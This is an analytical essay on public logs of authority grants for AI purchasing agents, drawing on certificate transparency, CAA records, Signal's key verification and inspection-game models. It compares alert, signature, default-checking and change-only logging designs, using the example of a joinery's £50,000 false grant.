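Mexico offers a partial test of that warning. Ford fitted Lojack to certain new models in some states but not others, so thieves could work out which cars had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* found that the risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, but that thefts equal to 18 per cent of the reduction moved to unprotected cars of the same models in other states. Most of the reduction was therefore a net fall in theft, though the owners of the unprotected cars were worse off. By the same logic, firms that watch a grant log would protect others best by not revealing that they watch it.

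The inspection game, a standard model of lawbreakers and inspectors, shows why too few firms may monitor their agents. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to pay for an inspection. Crime is not worthwhile for the citizen when the chance of an inspection is greater than the gain from the crime divided by the penalty. Inspection is not worthwhile for the inspector when the crime rate is lower than the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching someone.

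The joinery's owner is the inspector here, and gains little from watching. If one grant in 100,000 is false, as in the earlier example, and the joinery makes four grants a year, it can expect a false one about once in 25,000 years. Even if a monitor had a 34 per cent chance of saving the full £50,000, it would be worth only 68p a year to the joinery. The owner would be right not to spend an hour on it. If every owner reasoned this way, nobody would watch, and false grants would become more common until watching was worthwhile again.

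Ishikawa and Fontanari find cycles of this kind when they model large populations whose members copy whoever is doing better. They also find that high penalties reduce crime in smaller populations, but not when inspectors are extremely scarce. Crime that starts out rare can then take over. The model is too simple to predict what would happen with a grant log, since real issuers don't just copy one another. But it suggests that an early period without fraud would be poor evidence of safety.

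A body with a duty to inspect could avoid some of this. *Recursive Inspection Games (2014)* studies a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. The joinery can't credibly promise to keep reading the log when it has nothing to gain, but an insurer or regulator could promise to sample it.

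### The size of the penalty

*Inspection and crime prevention (2013)* allows for inspections that miss some violations, as a monitor would. In the illustrative example, watching gives a 34 per cent chance of detection. If the penalty were ten times the gain, about 29 per cent of principals would have to watch to make a single false grant unprofitable. If only 10 per cent watched, the penalty would have to be more than 29 times the gain. Someone who stole £50,000 would have to expect to lose about £1.5 million if caught, a sum few thieves have.

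A platform that stole £50,000 from each of 100 random firms would gain £5 million and face a 97 per cent chance of exposure. The prospect of losing a business worth more than about £5.2 million would deter it. This is the strongest case for partial monitoring, and it requires a valuable business, many victims and someone able to impose the loss.

Hicks notes that on the web, only browser vendors can act against a bad certificate authority, by blocklisting it. A grant log would need banks and shops to agree to refuse grants from a dishonest platform, and they might hesitate if millions of genuine agents depended on that platform. Melara and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't deter a provider willing to attack its users openly.

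The issuer of a false grant may also be innocent. If a thief uses the owner's stolen password, an honest platform may follow all its rules and still issue one. Exposure then harms the platform, while the thief remains unknown. Melara and colleagues explain that with password-protected accounts, only the user knows for certain that she didn't request a change, and the provider can't prove that she did. An honest platform might therefore struggle to show that it did nothing wrong, and a dishonest one could blame a thief who doesn't exist.

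Repeated thefts could still damage a platform if customers decided that its login checks were poor. The platform would have a reason to improve them, but the log would pose little risk to an individual thief.

### Harm that is over in minutes

Whether someone has acted in time depends on what the action is for. A complaint made a year late can still help expose a dishonest platform, but it may be no use to the victim. So *a*, the chance of timely action, could be 80 per cent for punishing the issuer and close to zero for preventing the loss.

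Suppose a thief obtains the false £50,000 grant and the joinery's owner discovers it a week later. Revoking the grant saves about £46,000 if the thief is spending the money evenly over the 90 days, but nothing if the agent spent it all in the first few minutes. A thief who knows that people are watching therefore has a good reason to spend the money quickly.

Late discovery can still help if someone can undo the harm. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transactions once they discover fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before the banks start to cancel the transfers, so the need to keep recruiting mules limits how much thieves can steal. But cryptocurrency payments are usually final, and no one can recall confidential files once an agent has sent copies to a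 stranger.

Discovery also helps if the thief would otherwise steal again. After one report, the platform could search for other grants that named the same fourth supplier and revoke them before their agents spent anything. That would protect other firms even if the joinery never recovered its money.

### Threats that a thinly watched log would deter

A log that few customers check would be most useful against an established platform that had to forge many grants to make fraud worthwhile and didn't know which customers were checking. It would also help expose widespread errors, such as a software fault that added a zero to thousands of spending limits. Such a fault would affect customers whether or not they checked the log, and a platform that expected those who did to find it would have a reason to test its software properly.

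The log would do much less to deter a clerk who forged one grant for a friend, a thief who picked firms without monitors, or a platform that knew who had turned on alerts. It would hardly deter a thief who used a stolen password to make a quick, irreversible payment, since the thief would have no reputation to lose.

More monitors would strengthen the deterrent, but they wouldn't protect every victim. Even if every principal in the example had a monitor, two-thirds of false grants would still get through.

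## Which designs would need less human attention?

In the previous example, principals with monitors missed false grants mainly because they failed to recognise them. Software could do more to identify false grants. It could alert the principal only when a grant doesn't match their own records, or check grants against rules they have published. Platforms could also make a grant invalid until the principal signs it, or supply software that checks the log for every customer by default. Each design reduces the number of entries people have to read, but each has a weakness that a thief could exploit.

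### Alerts only for unexpected grants

Cloudflare knows which certificates it has ordered for its customers, but until 2026 its alert service couldn't use that information, because one system ordered the certificates and another read the logs. Yang and Nakarikanti explain why the obvious fix, matching certificates by fingerprint, failed. The alert service computed a fingerprint of each certificate it found, but the ordering system couldn't compute the same fingerprint until the final certificate arrived. By then the alert service had already found the pre-certificate in the log and sent the alert.

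The engineers needed an identifier that existed before anything reached the log and never changed afterwards. They chose the certificate's public key:

1. The ordering system creates a new pair of keys for each certificate.
2. Before it requests the certificate, it records a hash of the public key.
3. The CA logs the pre-certificate, and the final certificate follows.
4. The alert service reads each entry and hashes the public key in it.
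5. If that hash is on record, the service sends nothing. Otherwise it emails the customer.

An outsider would find this filter hard to exploit. A rogue certificate with the attacker's own key wouldn't match any record. One that copied a recorded key would match, but the attacker couldn't use it without the private key, which only Cloudflare has.

Some noise remains even with the filter. Cloudflare tells customers in its documentation that every alert is worth a quick look, but that most are routine.

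The joinery's software could filter grants in the same way, but it should hash all the terms, written in a fixed order and format, and not just the agent's key. Blackburn and colleagues hash individual payments this way, so that a change to the payee, the amount or any other material detail produces a different hash. If the software hashed only the key, a clerk at the platform could add a zero to the spending limit and the false grant would still match. The software should also accept each recorded hash only once, so that a second copy of a genuine grant would set off an alert.

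The owner would then receive one alert, about the false £50,000 grant, and none about the genuine £5,000 one. This would work whether a clerk had made a mistake or a thief had stolen the owner's platform password. It wouldn't help if the owner had clicked through a consent screen that listed a fourth supplier where it was easy to miss, because the software would have recorded the click as approval.

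A thief who controlled the joinery's software could defeat the filter by recording the hash of a false grant and then requesting that grant. The grant would match the recorded hash, so the owner wouldn't receive even the routine notice that an unfiltered service would have sent.

The list of expected grants therefore needs protection from the systems it is used to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent does not write. By the same principle, the purchasing agent shouldn't be able to add to the list. The owner could approve additions on a phone that the office computer can't control. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

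### Rules published in advance

Domain owners already publish rules of this kind in Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) records, the DNS records that name the certification authorities (CAs) allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Before issuing a certificate for www.example.com, a CA must look for a record at that name, then at example.com, then at com, and obey the first one it finds. The CA/Browser Forum made this check compulsory in 2017.

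The standard for these records, *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record* (Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Hoffman-Andrews, 2019), allows outsiders to treat a mismatch between a certificate and a CAA record as a possible violation. But browsers must not reject a certificate because of a mismatch, since the record may have changed after the certificate was issued. A CAA record also can't stop a CA that the domain owner has named in it from misissuing certificates.

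Outsiders have caught real violations this way. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* reports that GoDaddy issued certificates after accepting any name that fitted a certain pattern, instead of only its own. GoDaddy confirmed the error. But the researchers knew of nobody who publicly ran such checks continuously, and they thought most of the other mismatches they found were false alarms. Mismatches became much more common when more than 30 minutes passed between a certificate's issue and the check. CAs may also rely on a CAA record that is eight hours old, and the DNS keeps no history that could settle a dispute.

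Few domain owners publish CAA records, though the share depends on which domains researchers count. *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (Ruohonen, 2018) found them on just under 2 per cent of a sample of popular domains. *ZDNS* (2023) found them on 1.7 per cent of 64 million domains, and *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) on 5.2 per cent of 4 million.

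The highest figure comes from *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 90 days of requests to one large CA in early 2024. It reports that CAA records covered 13.3 per cent of domains, or 26.9 million. Those numbers imply a total of about 202 million domains, but the paper also reports that the requests covered 400.8 million, which would make the share 6.7 per cent. Both percentages include domains that inherit a record from a parent domain, which may have a different owner.

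Most of these rules are also very general. Of the domains with a record that Cimaszewski and colleagues studied, only 96,700, or fewer than one in 250, restricted certificates to a particular account at the CA or a particular way of proving control. Yet jabber.ru needed such a rule, because a record that only named Let's Encrypt would have permitted the interceptors' certificates. *ZDNS* found that only 6.9 per cent of domains with a CAA record gave a contact for reporting violations, so an outsider who noticed a violation might not know whom to tell.

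Owners also make mistakes when they write the rules. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* found 1,319 domains whose owners had put several parts of the record into the field for the CA's name. Many had apparently copied the same faulty text. Two others misspelt "issue", which in at least one case removed the restriction the owner had meant to impose.

The joinery could publish a rule naming the only platform allowed to issue grants in its name. The rule would reveal little about the business, and any bank could recognise a grant from another platform as false. A thief with the owner's password for the permitted platform could still issue false grants that pass this check. Publishing a limit of £500 per order would catch more false grants, but it would also reveal more about the business to competitors and thieves.

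A grant log could avoid the timing problem by storing the rules alongside the grants. Anyone could see which rule applied when the platform issued a grant, and a bank could refuse a grant that broke it. A thief might try to loosen the rule first, so the log could delay any loosening for two days and alert the owner at once. Such changes should be rare enough for the alert to stand out. The rules would also need definite limits, which most of the rules written by Yan's participants lacked.

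### Grants that need the principal's signature

A stricter design would make each grant invalid until the owner signed it. The platform would draft the grant and send it to the owner's phone. The phone would display the terms and, after a fingerprint check, sign a hash of them with a key that never leaves the device. The platform would log the grant with both signatures, and banks and suppliers would refuse any grant that the owner had not signed.

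If a clerk added a zero after the owner had signed, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. A thief with the owner's password would also need the phone. The design would protect inattentive owners better than alerts do, because a false grant wouldn't take effect if the owner ignored the request for a signature, whereas it stays in force if the owner ignores an alert.

The drawback is that it brings back approval prompts, and the number depends on what needs a signature. Blackburn and colleagues let an agent act alone within its limits, but require a person to approve the exact transaction before the agent pays someone new or exceeds a spending limit. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites results for AITH, a delegation protocol under which agents carried out 79.5 per cent of actions alone, software blocked 14.4 per cent, and 6.1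 per cent went to a person. These second-hand figures may not fit a purchasing agent. If they did, an agent that took 40 actions a day would send the owner about 220 requests in 90 days, compared with one if the owner signed only the grant.

People can be fooled even when a request for their signature is rare and important. In early 2025, thieves stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign transfers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the attackers had compromised the website where all the signers reviewed transactions. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but they gave the attackers control of the wallet. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers hadn't checked the full details on the separate device that held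 their keys.

The joinery's phone should therefore display the same data it signs, not a summary supplied by the platform. The owner would still have to read it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command they were shown, though they were answering far more prompts than the owner would.

Replacing a lost phone creates another risk, because a thief could try to use the process that lets the owner register a new key. If that process required only a password, the signature would add little protection.

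### Checking the log by default

Most people don't sign up for optional alerts, as HM Land Registry's experience shows. The messaging app Signal avoids this problem by checking each user's own key automatically. Like CONIKS, Signal keeps a directory of the public keys that people use for private messages. Yen (2026) explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that Signal logs every change to the directory, and that each user's app regularly looks up that user's entry. The check is on by default, though users can turn it off. Users still have to press a button to check a contact's key.

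Signal's app can check the entry because it created the user's key and so has a record of what the entry should contain. No device starts out with a similar record of everything a firm has agreed to. Default checking would therefore work for grants only if the principal's software kept a list of approved grants, as in the Cloudflare design. Without that list, the software would send every principal a stream of routine alerts.

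Outside auditors can't supply the missing knowledge of which key changes are real. Trail of Bits (2026) runs one of three auditors that check whether Signal operates its system honestly. But Yen notes that a fake key change would look legitimate to an auditor if Signal's servers had added it correctly. Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) also warn, in *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, that trust becomes concentrated in a few auditors if users rely on them to confirm that everyone sees the same log.

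A thief can also take over the account. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* states that the feature doesn't prevent impersonation or account compromise. If a thief moved the joinery's account to another phone, the thief's phone would check the log instead of the joinery's, and it would find exactly the grants the thief expected.

### Logging only new or changed grants

Short-lived grants could fill the log with renewals. If a larger firm had 200 agents and renewed each one's grant every hour, the log would gain 4,800 entries a day (200 × 24), which would take nearly seven hours to read at five seconds each. If the log recorded only new or changed grants, and 2 per cent of the grants changed each week, it would gain four entries a week.

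This would also make a false grant easier to find. If the firm had one a year, it would be one of about 200 entries, rather than one of 1.75 million in a log that recorded every renewal. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but even if half the grants changed each week, the firm would have only 100 entries to read that week.

Eskandarian and colleagues describe a way to do this for certificates that last only a day or so. The CA puts a large batch of them into a Merkle tree and logs only the root hash, with a marker showing that the entry covers the whole batch. Each certificate comes with a short proof that it belongs to the tree. Similarly, a platform could prepare 2,160 hourly grants to cover 90 days and log them as one entry. A bank would need only about 12 hashes to check any of them. To stop the agent, the platform would withhold the remaining grants.

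The log would have to record every change in the terms, however small. If it left out increases of less than 5 per cent, a thief could raise a £500 limit by 4.9 per cent at each hourly renewal. The limit would pass £5,000 in just over two days without any of the increases appearing in the log.

A log of changes can't reveal the misuse of an existing grant, so a thief who took control of an agent could keep renewing its genuine grant undetected. Hourly expiry may not limit the damage much either, because an agent can place many orders in an hour. Tallam cites work by Parakhin showing that the number of unauthorised actions grows with both the agent's speed and the lifetime of its permission. Limiting the number of uses avoids this, because an agent with a grant for three orders can place only three, however fast it works.

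### What a public grant log reveals

A larger firm would have more to lose from a public log than the joinery. Competitors could count its agents and see which departments were automating. A new grant that named a specialist law firm might reveal a takeover before it was announced. A private individual's grant to book appointments at a particular clinic could disclose an illness.

Information that helps an investigator can also harm privacy. South recommends that credentials identify both the person who delegated authority and the agent using it, so that records show who authorised each action. If the log were public, criminals could use the same details to work out which employee to impersonate or trick.

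Hiding the terms would help, but an ordinary hash wouldn't hide them well. Many spending limits are round numbers, so an outsider could hash likely values until one matched. Server names are also easy to guess, and Eskandarian and colleagues designed commitments for them that prevent this by mixing in a secret random number. The final certificate contains both the name and the random number, so a visitor's browser can check them against the log, while other readers of the log learn only the company's main domain.

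A monitor that can't see the details has much less to check. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that it compare the number of certificates in the log with the number the owner expects. If the joinery had made one grant and the log held two, the monitor would detect the extra one. But it wouldn't detect a clerk adding a zero to the genuine grant, because the number of grants would stay the same.

Hiding the principals' names would exclude outsiders from monitoring almost entirely. *Speranza* (2023), a design for signing software without revealing the signer's identity, acknowledges that this makes it harder to monitor an issuer for particular identities. It adds that an alternative technique would let the holder of a secret key work out the code that stands for their own name and search for it. The joinery could then find its own entries, but an outsider like Andrew Ayer, who found Symantec's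 certificates for example.com, would have no name to search for.

If a grant's terms are hidden, outsiders also can't check whether its limit complies with a published limit of £500. A possible solution is a range proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a hidden number lies within certain bounds without revealing it. Eskandarian and colleagues use range proofs to show that a log has left out a certificate. A platform could in principle attach a range proof to each grant, so that anyone could confirm that the limit was no more than £500 without seeing the grant's terms.

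### How the designs compare

The table lists the conditions for detection that each design improves. None of the designs ensures that a grant enters the log, which depends on banks and shops refusing unlogged grants.

| Design | Condition it improves | What people still have to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only for unexpected grants | Someone recognises the grant as unauthorised | Answer alerts about grants that don't match | A thief controls the list of expected grants |
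| Published rules | Someone recognises the grant, including outsiders | Set definite limits and keep them up to date | The false grant obeys the rules |
| Principal's signature | Someone recognises the grant and acts before it takes effect | Read and sign each grant | A false display tricks the owner into signing |
| Checking by default | A monitor finds the grant | Respond when the software reports a problem | The software has no record of what the firm agreed to |
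| Logging only new or changed grants | Someone recognises the grant among fewer entries | Read the remaining entries | A thief misuses an existing grant |

Default checking and the filter for expected grants would work best together, because default checking finds the entries and the filter helps identify false ones. In the earlier example, a principal had a 3.4 per cent chance of catching a false grant. If default checking gave every principal a monitor, the filter raised the chance of recognising a false grant from 50 to 95 per cent, and nothing else changed, the overall chance would rise to about 65 per cent (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.8). These figures are guesses, and they assume that the thief doesn't control the principal's software.

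The software could also suspend any unexpected grant until the owner replied. If that raised the chance of acting in time from 80 to 95 per cent, the overall chance would reach about 77 per cent. A log that could prove its search results complete would raise the overall chance further. But if the owner had agreed to a higher limit over the phone and forgotten to record it, the purchasing agent would stop working until the owner saw the alert.
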